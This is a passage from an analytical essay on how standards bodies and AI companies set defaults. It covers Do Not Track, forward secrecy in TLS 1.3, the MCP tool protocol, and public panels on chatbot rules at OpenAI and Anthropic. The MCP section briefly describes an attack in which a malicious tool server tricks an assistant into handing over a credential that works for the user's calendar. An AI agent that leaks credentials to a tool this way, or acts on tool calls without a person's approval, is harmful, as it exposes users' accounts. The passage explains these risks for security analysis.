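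C2PA and WITNESS also seem to disagree about legal mandates. Rosenthol told Kaye and Dixon in 2025 that anyone who wanted to mandate C2PA could do so, but that C2PA recommended mandating "content provenance" in general, without specifying the technical details. WITNESS had wanted to resist either kind of mandate if people needed provenance to be trusted or visible. A general mandate would let companies choose the technology, but the bystander might still be unable to opt out of having a record.

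### The proposal for an independent body

An app could follow C2PA's specification and still attach a location to every photograph without asking, because C2PA only encourages implementers to give users control. WITNESS saw the conformance programme as a chance to deal with such cases. It proposed an independent body to examine products that meet the technical rules but break the law, violate human rights or go against C2PA's purpose. The body would be able to recommend penalties, including revoking a product's certificate.

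Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory set four conditions for the body. Its findings must be able to trigger action within the conformance programme, and it must be independent of implementers, certificate authorities and C2PA itself. Its members should come from different regions and backgrounds, and it should work under a public charter that allows appeals.

In its June 2024 list of responses to harms, C2PA had already called for "parallel compliance mechanisms" to enforce its principles. A year later, WITNESS described its proposal as "still under conceptual development". The Administering Authority's published role is to vet products before approval, while WITNESS wanted a body that could also respond after a product had harmed someone.

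The power to revoke certificates would be risky, because a government might press the body to revoke the certificate of an app that protesters depend on. WITNESS's conditions on independence and appeals would reduce that risk. Revocation could stop a harmful app from signing new trusted records, but it couldn't undo the app's earlier disclosure of locations.

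## Case records of tracking, encryption and AI agents' use of tools

C2PA's safeguards are still changing, so it is too early to say how the arguments over them will end. Two older protocol disputes have ended, and their records show what products did afterwards. At W3C, a working group spent more than seven years on a signal asking websites not to track people. At the IETF, banks asked a working group to keep a weaker form of encryption, and the group refused. By contrast, one company wrote the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools, and others joined later.

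### Do Not Track

Advertising companies place code on many websites, so they can tell when the same person reads about an illness on one site and shops on another. With Do Not Track, a browser adds the line `DNT: 1` to its requests to tell recipients that the user would rather not be tracked. Doty (2020), in *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards*, calls the mechanism "expressive rather than self-enforcing", since the line blocks nothing itself and relies on the companies that receive it to cooperate.

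US privacy groups proposed a national list of tracking domains in 2007, and the idea gained momentum in 2010 when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, backed it. Internet Explorer supported the Do Not Track signal by March 2011 and Safari by April, according to LWN, before anyone had agreed what a website should do when it received the signal. W3C's working group first met that September to decide this.

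An early W3C list shows 23 member organizations represented in the group. Fifteen were companies, including Google, Facebook and Yahoo, and three were trade associations. The rest were Stanford University, the Mozilla Foundation, W3C itself and two policy groups. The FTC, a German data protection authority and advocates such as Consumer Watchdog took part as invited experts. Regulators and privacy groups therefore took part from the start but were heavily outnumbered.

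By March 2014 the group had grown to 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts (Tene and Hughes 2014, *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*). The Digital Advertising Alliance attended alongside its member trade groups and several of those groups' own members. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and invited expert, thought advertisers did this to make agreement harder, not to win votes. This is an opponent's view of their motives, but the group worked by consensus, so extra objectors would have made agreement harder whatever the intent.

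Keeping up with the group's work took a lot of time. By March 2014 it had held 105 conference calls of about 90 minutes each, or 158 hours in all, and seven multi-day meetings after its first one. Its mailing list had more than 9,000 messages, which would take another 150 hours to read at a minute each. Company lawyers did this as part of their jobs, while many advocates did it unpaid. Some industry participants complained that small advertising firms also lacked the resources to keep up, which left participation to multinationals.

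Tene and Hughes also report that lawyers and government relations staff gradually displaced the engineers who had dominated the group, citing a 2013 study by Nick Doty, W3C's staff contact for the group, and Deirdre Mulligan. Some participants regretted this because they thought engineers were more inclined to look for a solution. Mulligan and Doty advised the US government during the talks. In *Comments of Deirdre K. Mulligan and Nicholas P. Doty* (2012), they argued that openness is most valuable when it brings in a representative mix of people with the necessary expertise. They also thought that a good process could not make up for a poor result.

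### Microsoft's default and the end of the talks

The advertisers were willing to negotiate over a signal only if users had to turn it on, because they expected most people never to touch the setting. One participant told Tene and Hughes that the group had spent a year agreeing on "default off". Then, on 31 May 2012, Microsoft announced that the next Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. The browser still had more than half of the desktop market in 2014, so advertisers faced losing a large share of the people they tracked.

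Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed called Microsoft's decision a disaster for the talks, but they interviewed only six people, two of whom were officials who had worked on other privacy negotiations. Tene and Hughes are also inconsistent about how much damage it did, describing the process in one place as already stagnant and in another as in fairly good shape until outside events disrupted it. The group had certainly been in trouble before the decision. It had not agreed on what "tracking" meant, and its engineers disagreed about whether scrambling a person's identifier made the data anonymous.

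Outside pressure also produced the few concessions. Mayer recalled that advocates gave ground when Microsoft's move threatened the talks, and that advertisers hinted they might do the same when browser makers seemed ready to block tracking themselves. Mozilla announced in February 2013 that Firefox would do so. Mayer told AdExchanger that the browsers' technology had shifted leverage to consumers. In May 2013, the European digital rights network EDRi feared that if the talks failed, a "technical arms race" would follow. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the talks in September 2013.

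W3C closed the group in January 2019 and published its work as a note, which is not a W3C standard. The final text, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), settled the argument over the default in the advertisers' favour. A browser must leave the preference unset unless the user makes a deliberate choice, which could include installing a browser sold for its privacy. The reason given was that recipients would have no cause to respect a signal that a vendor had switched on for everyone.

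This is a fair point about what a signal means, but the rule applies it only when a signal is sent. Somebody who has never opened the settings page hasn't chosen to be tracked either. Yet the text lets websites interpret a missing signal as they see fit, unless the law requires otherwise, so the tracking continues.

The exception for the law was typical of the group's arguments. For *What Rules the Internet?*, Rossi (2020) searched more than 340,000 W3C emails and interviewed ten participants in its privacy groups. Several interviewees saw standards as separate from legislation, but participants often cited laws to support their positions, and some of those laws influenced parts of the text.

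Few companies acted on the signal. Fielding and Singer say their work stopped because of insufficient deployment, and work on W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, the companion document on how websites should comply, ended for the same reason. Microsoft had already stopped sending the signal by default in 2015. Browser makers turned to blocking, which needs no cooperation from advertisers. Firefox began blocking known tracking cookies by default for all users in 2019, and Safari blocked all third-party cookies in 2020. Google, which sells advertising, decided in 2025 to keep letting Chrome users choose whether to allow third-party cookies.

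California has since given a similar signal legal force. Websites there already had to honour a browser's request not to sell or share a person's data, but browser makers didn't have to offer a way to send one, according to BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025). From 1 January 2027 they must provide an easy-to-find setting for this, as Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) explains. Users still have to turn it on, which is close to what advertisers had been ready to discuss before Microsoft's announcement, but advertisers can no longer ignore the signal.

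### Forward secrecy in TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. In older versions, the browser could choose a secret and send it encrypted with the website's long-term RSA key. Anyone who recorded the traffic and later obtained that key could read every recorded visit. Forward secrecy prevents this by giving each connection its own temporary key.

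The usual method is called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The two sides share a public number *g* and a public prime *p*. The browser picks a secret *a* and the server picks a secret *b*, and they send each other

A = *g*ᵃ mod *p*  and  B = *g*ᵇ mod *p*

Both can calculate the same key, because Bᵃ mod *p* = Aᵇ mod *p*. With small values of *g* = 5, *p* = 23, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, they exchange 8 and 19 and arrive at the key 2. An eavesdropper sees both exchanged numbers but can't work out the key from them if the numbers are of realistic size. Both sides then throw away their secrets, and the website uses its long-term key only to prove its identity.

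If the server keeps using *b* = 15, the exchange loses forward secrecy, although the messages look the same as before. When the next visitor picks 7 and sends 17, anyone who has a copy of *b* can calculate 17¹⁵ mod 23 to get that visitor's key, which is also 15. They can do the same for every other visitor.

### The banks' late request

The IETF's TLS working group removed RSA key exchange from the draft of version 1.3 in mid-2014, according to Rapid7 (2016). More than two years later, on 22 September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry group, wrote to object. BITS represented about 100 of the 150 largest financial companies in the United States. These companies could afford to take part, and the drafts and mailing list had been public throughout.

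Banks decrypted traffic inside their own networks to find malware, fraud and faults. The law also required them to keep some employees' communications in readable form. Kennedy argued that the alternatives were worse. Software on each machine would be hard to maintain, and a supervised employee might disable it. Exporting each temporary key would not work well on busy servers, and devices that decrypted and re-encrypted traffic in transit would slow everything down. Kennedy asked the group to delay its last call until it adopted a workable solution. In November, *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center* (Fenter and Witty, 2016) made the case to the group at an IETF meeting.

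Green published the compromise proposal, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman*, in July 2017. Green accepted that temporary keys were better in nearly all respects but said they didn't work with companies' existing monitoring tools. Under the proposal, servers inside a data centre would reuse one Diffie-Hellman key, as in the example above. Connections from the public internet would keep forward secrecy up to the edge of the data centre.

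Opponents replied that no technical measure could confine the method to data centres, so somebody could use it to wiretap the public internet. *Strengthening Internet Security and Accommodating Data Center Requirements* (2017), a personal view on the IETF's blog, judged that the proposal was unlikely to go further. It sympathised with the data-centre operators and suggested meeting their needs with a separate protocol. It also pointed out that companies didn't need the IETF's permission to reuse a key on their own servers. The banks wanted the IETF to provide a standard way of doing this, which vendors could support and regulators could accept.

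The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 with forward secrecy in every ordinary connection to a website, and the major browsers adopted it.

### The variant at ETSI

BITS had by then taken the idea to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, according to PortSwigger's *No going back on forward secrecy*. This is the clearest example in these records of a company or industry group choosing a friendlier forum. In October 2018 ETSI published "eTLS", which its *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) describes as an implementation variant of TLS 1.3 for enterprise networks and data centres.

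In *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, Belyavsky (2018) quotes two differences between the variant and TLS 1.3. The server reuses its key, and its certificate must carry a notice saying so. The notice partly answers the wiretapping objection because a browser could look for it and refuse to connect. But Popov (2018), a Microsoft engineer writing in an IETF thread of the same name, found a sentence in ETSI's text that let operators omit the notice in "some essential circumstances". Popov expected some operators to count blocked connections as such a circumstance, which would let them drop the notice once browsers began to act on it.

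The digital rights group EFF called the variant "snake oil" and advised people not to use it. ETSI later renamed it Enterprise Transport Security. Fenter (2021) still recommended it to the US standards agency NIST in slides for an August 2020 talk, partly because it required changes only to servers. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many data centres use it, since they would use it on private networks.

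The banks' underlying problem was real and persisted. NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3* (2024) was still a preliminary draft more than seven years after Kennedy's letter. The IETF has since moved further from the banks' position. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2025) would withdraw RSA key exchange from the older version of TLS as well, and discourage a common form of key reuse.

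### How MCP's safeguards changed

An AI model that only writes text can't delete a file or book a flight, but it can send a request to another program that can. MCP standardises these requests. An app such as a chatbot connects to one or more servers, each of which offers tools, and the model chooses which tool to call. The two most important safety defaults are whether the app and the server check each other's credentials and whether a person approves the call before the tool runs.

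| Version | Authentication and permissions | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None in the core protocol | A person should be able to refuse a tool call |
| March 2025 | Optional framework | Unchanged |
| June 2025 | Apps that use the framework must say which server a pass is for | Unchanged; servers may now ask the user questions |
| November 2025 | Apps can ask for further permissions as they need them | Unchanged |
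| July 2026 | Apps must check which login service answered them | Servers must not prompt the user out of the blue |

The optional framework builds on OAuth, an IETF standard that lets a person give an app a limited pass to an account without sharing the password. This creates a new danger when one app connects to many servers. For example, a criminal who runs a weather tool could trick an assistant into handing over a pass that also works for the user's calendar, and then read the user's appointments. To fix this, the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list for June requires apps to name the intended server when they request a pass. The Model Context Protocol (2025) list for November adds a way to request permissions in stages, so that an assistant needn't ask for everything at the start.

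The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July 2026 release candidate describes six more proposals on authorization. One requires apps to check the name of the login service that sent a response, because an attacker could otherwise pass off one service's response as another's. Login services may still omit the name, and only a future version will expect apps to reject responses without it. The final version, published that month, also lists the authorization changes among its main features.

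The rules on human approval changed much less. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions, a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call. The overview used "must" for getting the user's consent, but in lower case, and the specification treats "must" as binding only in capitals. An app could therefore carry out every call without asking and still claim to conform. The maintainers also acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce consent.

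The July 2026 version contains the closest thing to a binding rule on human control. It requires that a server ask the user something only while handling a request from the user's app, which earlier versions only recommended. A prompt such as "Delete 3 files?" must therefore relate to something that the user or the user's agent started. This should make it harder for a malicious server to trick people with unexpected prompts, but it doesn't require anyone to ask before a tool deletes the files. The same release lets servers supply their own buttons and forms. Each action goes through the consent process that the app uses for ordinary tool calls, so these actions are poorly protected if the app maker has built a weak process.

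### From Anthropic to a foundation

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. By then it was already the "de-facto standard" for its purpose, according to Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025). The 2025 changes to authentication all came before the transfer, so the foundation can't have caused them. MCP also had numbered public proposals by then, but the change lists don't give names or employers with the numbers, so readers can see that a safeguard changed but not which company pressed for it.

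The clearest change since the transfer has been procedural. Maintainers must now keep a feature in the specification for at least 12 months after marking it for removal. A standards-track proposal can't become final until the official test suite includes a test for it. The test requirement could make a "must" more meaningful, since anyone can run the test on a product. Testing will probably work better for authentication than for approval, because software can easily check whether an app rejects a false name but not whether a person read a prompt before clicking "yes".

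The leadership changed less. The Agentic AI Foundation lists a chair from Anthropic and a co-chair from Microsoft for its technical committee, which still has no members from civil society.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets AI agents from different companies give each other work, has a similar origin. Google announced it in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies and handed it to the Linux Foundation in June, whereas Anthropic kept MCP for over a year before transferring it. Unlike MCP, Agent2Agent also had authentication from the start, and each agent's public description lists the credentials callers need. This difference probably has more to do with the intended users than with who took part. Google designed its protocol for businesses whose agents would connect to unfamiliar agents, while early MCP servers often ran on the user's own computer.

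Open standards bodies have mostly worked on issues peripheral to these protocols. The IETF chartered a working group in 2025 on how automated programs can prove their identity to websites. Engineers from Google and Microsoft have worked in a W3C community group, rather than a chartered working group, on WebMCP, a 2026 draft that would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser.

The IETF may have influenced agents most so far through older documents. MCP's rules on naming the intended server and checking the login service both come from RFCs that the IETF wrote for OAuth, so MCP's maintainers could require a known remedy rather than invent one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) puts broader representation last of five phases in a roadmap for standards bodies. That may be too late for agent protocols, since MCP was in wide use within a year.

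### What decided each default

| | Do Not Track | TLS 1.3 | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Advertisers, browser makers, regulators, privacy groups | Protocol designers, academics, network operators; banks from 2016 | Anthropic, then other AI and software companies |
| Missing or scarce | Small firms, ordinary users | Banks, for the first two years after the change | Consumer and human rights groups |
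| Default at stake | Whether a browser asks sites not to track | Whether old traffic stays secret if a key leaks | Whether tools need credentials and approval |
| Decision | Off unless the user turns it on | Forward secrecy required | Stricter rules on credentials; approval recommended |
| Products | Most recipients ignored the signal; some browsers blocked trackers | Browsers adopted it; some enterprises sought a variant | App makers design their own approval step |

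Large, well-funded industries objected in both of the finished disputes, but only the advertisers got their way. The main difference was what would happen if nobody agreed. Advertisers could keep tracking people for as long as the W3C group argued. The TLS draft already contained forward secrecy when the banks arrived, so the banks needed a consensus to change it. This fits the theory that consensus favours whatever is already in place, and it means a protection is much safer once it is in the draft.

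The protections also differed in who had to cooperate. A browser can refuse an RSA key exchange, but it can't make an advertising company honor a request not to track. Advertisers could therefore block the protection formally, by withholding consent to the standard, or in practice, by ignoring the signal. Broad participation produced deadlock at W3C because the group needed the consent of members whose income depended on the outcome, and had no law to fall back on if they refused. Excluding them would not have solved the problem, because they would still have ignored the signal.

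At the IETF, a mixed group helped to keep a strong default, because people with no stake in the banks' equipment could explain why a tool for data centres was dangerous elsewhere. But the group had chosen that default while the banks were absent, so broad participation doesn't explain the original choice. If the banks had come in 2014, they might have weakened the default, or the group might have had time to design a separate monitoring protocol and avoid the need for the ETSI variant.

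Implementers acting alone have both strengthened and weakened defaults. Microsoft switched Do Not Track on and later off again, and Firefox and Safari eventually gave their users more protection than the W3C group could agree on. MCP's developers tightened the rules on credentials with little sign of pressure from civil society, probably because stolen credentials hurt their business customers as well as the public. But a compulsory approval step would slow down agents that are marketed as working unattended. Approval remained a recommendation through 2025, and the absence of consumer groups is most likely to matter for this safeguard.

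## Public consultations on how AI models should behave

The company that makes a chatbot also writes the rules for its conversations, so consumer groups have no committee to join. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked members of the public what they want. A company can do this through an open form, where anyone can choose to comment, or through a panel of people it selects.

### Open forms and recruited panels

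The people who fill in an open form are mostly those with strong feelings. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 5% of them want it to write erotica (all figures are invented). If one in 100 of those users fills in the form and one in 10,000 of the others does, the company gets 500 comments from supporters and 95 from everyone else, so support appears to be 84%. A random panel of 1,000 users would include about 50 supporters, or 5%.

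The advantage of a form is that respondents choose the subject. A nurse who notices that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about a drug can report it even if nobody at the company thought to ask. A company needs representative respondents if it wants to say what the public prefers, but not if it only wants to find mistakes.

OpenAI has used open feedback to describe what people prefer. In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "many users and developers" had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in May 2024, without giving a number. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published the same day, invited further comments through a link. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI didn't report how many people had responded or where they lived. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such figures either. Outsiders therefore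 can't tell whether the people who answer open calls are any more representative than a standards committee.

### A panel of a thousand people

By February 2025 OpenAI was also running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It said the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives but had already led to some changes in the text.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger effort to turn a panel's views into edits. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

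Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. These were invented requests to a chatbot, based on parts of the Model Spec where people might reasonably disagree, as Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal*, a later OpenAI study of the same panel. In one, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and gave their reasons. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different realistic opinions about the best reply, and its GPT-4o model supplied the fourth. Participants also scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own.

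The panel was too small to represent most of the countries in it. A third of the members were in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 people each. Even if OpenAI had picked those 37 at random, the margin of error on a 50% result would be about ±16 percentage points. They weren't a random sample, and in countries where few people read English, those who qualified were probably better educated than most people there.

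### What the 80% agreement measures

The participants never read the Model Spec. To compare their rankings with it, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that received the Model Spec and ranked the same four answers according to it. OpenAI reports that, with GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

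Four answers make six pairs. If agreement is counted pair by pair, as in the later study, 80% means that a typical participant and the ranker preferred the same answer in nearly five of the six pairs, compared with an average of three for random rankings.

A score like this can look good even if the ranker is useless on the hard choices. Suppose one of the four answers is so bad that everybody puts it last, including the ranker. That settles three of the six pairs. If the ranker does no better than a coin toss on the other three, the expected agreement is

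(3 + 1.5) / 6 = 75%

OpenAI tried to make the answers reflect realistic opinions, which should have made such easy cases less common. But the 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other.

The result also depends on which model does the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranker, GPT-5 Thinking, had already been trained on human preference data, and that this probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Its rankings might therefore match people's because of that training, whatever the Model Spec says. To test this, OpenAI could have the same model rank the answers without seeing the Model Spec. A drop in agreement from 80% to 55% would clearly show that the text matters, while a drop to only 78% would show that the model is good at predicting people's preferences.

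Some sentences in the Model Spec are also vague enough to support different rankings. OpenAI gives the example of a sentence telling the model to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". A strict reader and a loose reader could both apply it faithfully and disagree about which answer is best.

### From rankings to proposed rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into edits to the Model Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed edits, then used the ranker to test whether each edit brought the Model Spec closer to the panel's views. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted edits, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that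 participants would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't review hundreds of thousands of rankings this way.

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications, which its existing principles already supported, and changes of principle. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. The panel therefore had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

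OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against product changes already under way, its safety policy, and risks that a participant looking at one conversation couldn't see. The participants had no part in this review, and OpenAI didn't show them the final proposals, although people in the earlier pilots had reviewed proposed rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what the participants meant.

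### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

Two summaries of the August announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), list three requests and what OpenAI did with them.

| What participants wanted | Decision in August 2025 | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | Clarified an existing rule | In the October 2025 Model Spec |
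| More political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale | Still prohibited in October 2025 |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and safeguards | Announced in October 2025, shelved in March 2026 |

The adopted change appears in the October 2025 Model Spec. According to OwnYourAI, the spec had previously allowed "general persuasive political content". OpenAI (2025) now allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. The change probably had little practical effect, because the February version had already listed a persuasive speech for "Candidate X" as an acceptable answer. The new sentence would mainly help users whose requests a model had refused because the candidate was controversial. Campaigns gained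 little, since OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still bar them from using its products to create messages at scale.

A second change may also have come from the panel. The October version includes an example in which a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful, and a refusal counts as a violation. The same section of the February version has no such example. The panel and the ranker had earlier disagreed about criticism of pseudoscience, among other areas, which fits this explanation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the panel process with "several other improvements" in the 12 September 2025 version, but the entry doesn't list them.

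That September version also created a top level of rules, called "root", that nothing in a conversation can override. By October the ban on tailored political persuasion was at this level. The rule against erotica was one level down, where OpenAI can still make exceptions for particular products.

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the tailored political content. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they might reasonably have seen no harm in a letter written for one neighbour without considering a campaign that orders ten million of them. But this is a weakness of the questions, since a panel could consider mass persuasion if asked. The refusal doesn't show what participants would have wanted after hearing the argument about mass persuasion.

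### Who stopped the adult mode

The request for erotica had more support than any other. Users had asked for it through open feedback, a large share of the panel wanted it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that adults would get it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman then defended the decision against critics. In the Model Spec published later that month, OpenAI still said only that it was exploring the idea.

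OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, attributes this to objections from the three groups in its title. The objectors may have been right, since OpenAI had pointed out that the panel didn't weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. But people with a stake or role in the company stopped a change that the public consultation had favoured.

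### Later versions and actual behaviour

OpenAI doesn't credit the panel process in its release notes for any of the next three Model Spec updates. In October 2025 it added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the assistant. It added principles for teenagers that December and clarified them in August 2026. These are some of the most important safety defaults in the document. A general panel may not be the best source of advice on them, because a thousand people chosen to be varied will include few who have treated mania or lived with it.

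OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger rewrite on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Even when a change is adopted into the text, a model may not follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, so it may have favoured its own.

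*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies, mainly using each company's own models to judge compliance with that company's rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but it did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation, so users could have received tailored political persuasion that the rule prohibited. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude models should behave. A model could score perfectly by following rules that the public dislikes.

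### The CoVal dataset

OpenAI published the panel's responses for other researchers to use. In January 2026 it added CoVal, which focuses on why people preferred one answer to another. After Hitzig and colleagues removed unusable entries, CoVal contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, such as "Give a factual reply only." For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and some added their own.

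The panel had around 1,000 members, but its verdict on each prompt came from about 17 of them on average, perhaps six of them American.

The full version of CoVal keeps criteria that conflict. On the manager's question about avoiding women, participants wanted the chatbot both to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. For this prompt it dropped both of those criteria and kept four others:

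- warn about the legal risks
- challenge the stereotype
- point out the business advantages of having women in leadership
- don't encourage job advertisements aimed only at men

The result is easier to apply, but it hides disagreement about whether a chatbot should make moral judgments. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the panel's dominant views.

In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets adds

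*r* × *n*^(1/4)

to its score, where *r* is the average rating and *n* is the number of people who gave one. The total is then divided by the highest score an answer could get. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If one person writes a new criterion and rates it 10, it also contributes 10 × 1 = 10. The formula therefore gives a lone participant with strong feelings a lot of weight. But participants never saw each other's suggestions, so a good idea from one person had no chance to win support from the rest.

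A second study tested the scores with 982 people, 685 from the original panel and 297 newcomers from 31 countries. Participants ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When CoVal scored one answer higher than another, an individual participant preferred it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about 75% of pairs. That is useful to a company that has to choose one default for everyone, but individuals often preferred a different answer.

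The team then scored five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. An internal version that complies more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. The panel's criteria therefore seem to favour safeguards overall, even though its members wanted looser rules on erotica and political content.

Unlike JTC 21, CoVal gives outsiders a record of what participants wanted that anyone can reanalyse. A researcher could change the weights, or look only at prompts where people were split, to see whether OpenAI's conclusions hold. They would still be working with prompts that OpenAI chose.

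### Anthropic's two constitutions

An earlier experiment gave the public more control over the questions. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into technology, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles that a model learns to follow in training. Participants voted on each other's statements and could add new ones, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

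The organisers kept statements supported across the panel's opinion groups and left out the divisive ones. One rejected statement put the needs of marginalised communities first, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for disabled people.

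Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public's version showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. This is better evidence of the public's influence than a change in wording, because the only intended difference between the models was whose principles they were trained on. Both were research models, but in March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models.

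Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. The company said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and would probably consult people in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields for future versions. It didn't report using a public panel. Experts can find problems that a survey would miss, but Anthropic chose them, and their advice can't show what users want.

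### Correcting the skew or keeping control

The argument for panels is that they reach people whom standards bodies almost never hear from. A participant in Kenya could rank answers in an afternoon, without an employer paying for years of meetings. Time and money are the best-documented barriers to standards work, and a panel removes most of both barriers. The broad agreement that OpenAI found would also be reassuring if it held up, because it would mean that employees had mostly written the rules a wider group wanted.

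The two experiments suggest different levels of agreement between the public and the companies. OpenAI's participants ranked answers to the company's questions and agreed with its rules about 80% of the time. Anthropic's participants wrote their own principles, and about half of the ideas matched the company's. These figures measure different things in different groups, so they can't be compared directly. Still, people who can raise their own subjects have more chances to disagree. Someone ranking four answers to a single prompt, for instance, would have had little opportunity to say that they cared most about whether a chatbot should remember last month's conversations.

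OpenAI chose the participants, the prompts, the answers and the model that interpreted the rules, and its employees decided what to do with the results. In the terms used for standards bodies, the panel was consulted but had no part in the decision. The record of named requests also suggests that public influence was limited, since the only request OpenAI adopted and kept was a clarification. But three requests are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI was probably right to refuse the one on political targeting.

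A more representative panel wouldn't fix every skew. Suppose 20 members of a 1,000-person panel have lived with an abusive partner, and they want a chatbot to be more careful when someone asks how to find out where their spouse is. The other 980 may prefer a quick answer, and the average rating would mostly reflect their preference. Specialists were able to change the IETF's work on location trackers because they could explain a danger that the majority hadn't thought of. People with that kind of knowledge can't do this in a ranking exercise where participants don't talk to each other.

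So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have heard the preferences of a wider range of people through panels, but the panels have changed the rules only slightly and have not changed who approves them. OpenAI could test whether panels can have more influence by showing participants the exact wording it plans to adopt and the safety arguments against their requests, then publishing their votes before it decides.

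## Remedies tried and what each one changed

The panels that OpenAI and Anthropic recruited reached people who would probably never join a standards committee. Standards bodies have mostly tried other remedies. They have made it cheaper to attend, reserved places for particular groups, or told committees to have their drafts checked for particular harms.

A travel grant works if it brings someone new to the meeting, but that person may not change the standard's text, and manufacturers may ignore the text anyway. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a remedy changed who took part, the text, or the default that shipped. Most of the published evidence is about who took part.

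### Waivers, remote attendance and travel grants at the IETF

Until 2020 the IETF let people follow its meetings online for free. It introduced a fee, with waivers, when the pandemic moved the meetings online, and in 2023 it committed in RFC 9501 to always offering a free option. The waiver therefore mostly preserves access people already had, and it saves little compared with the cost of an expert's time.

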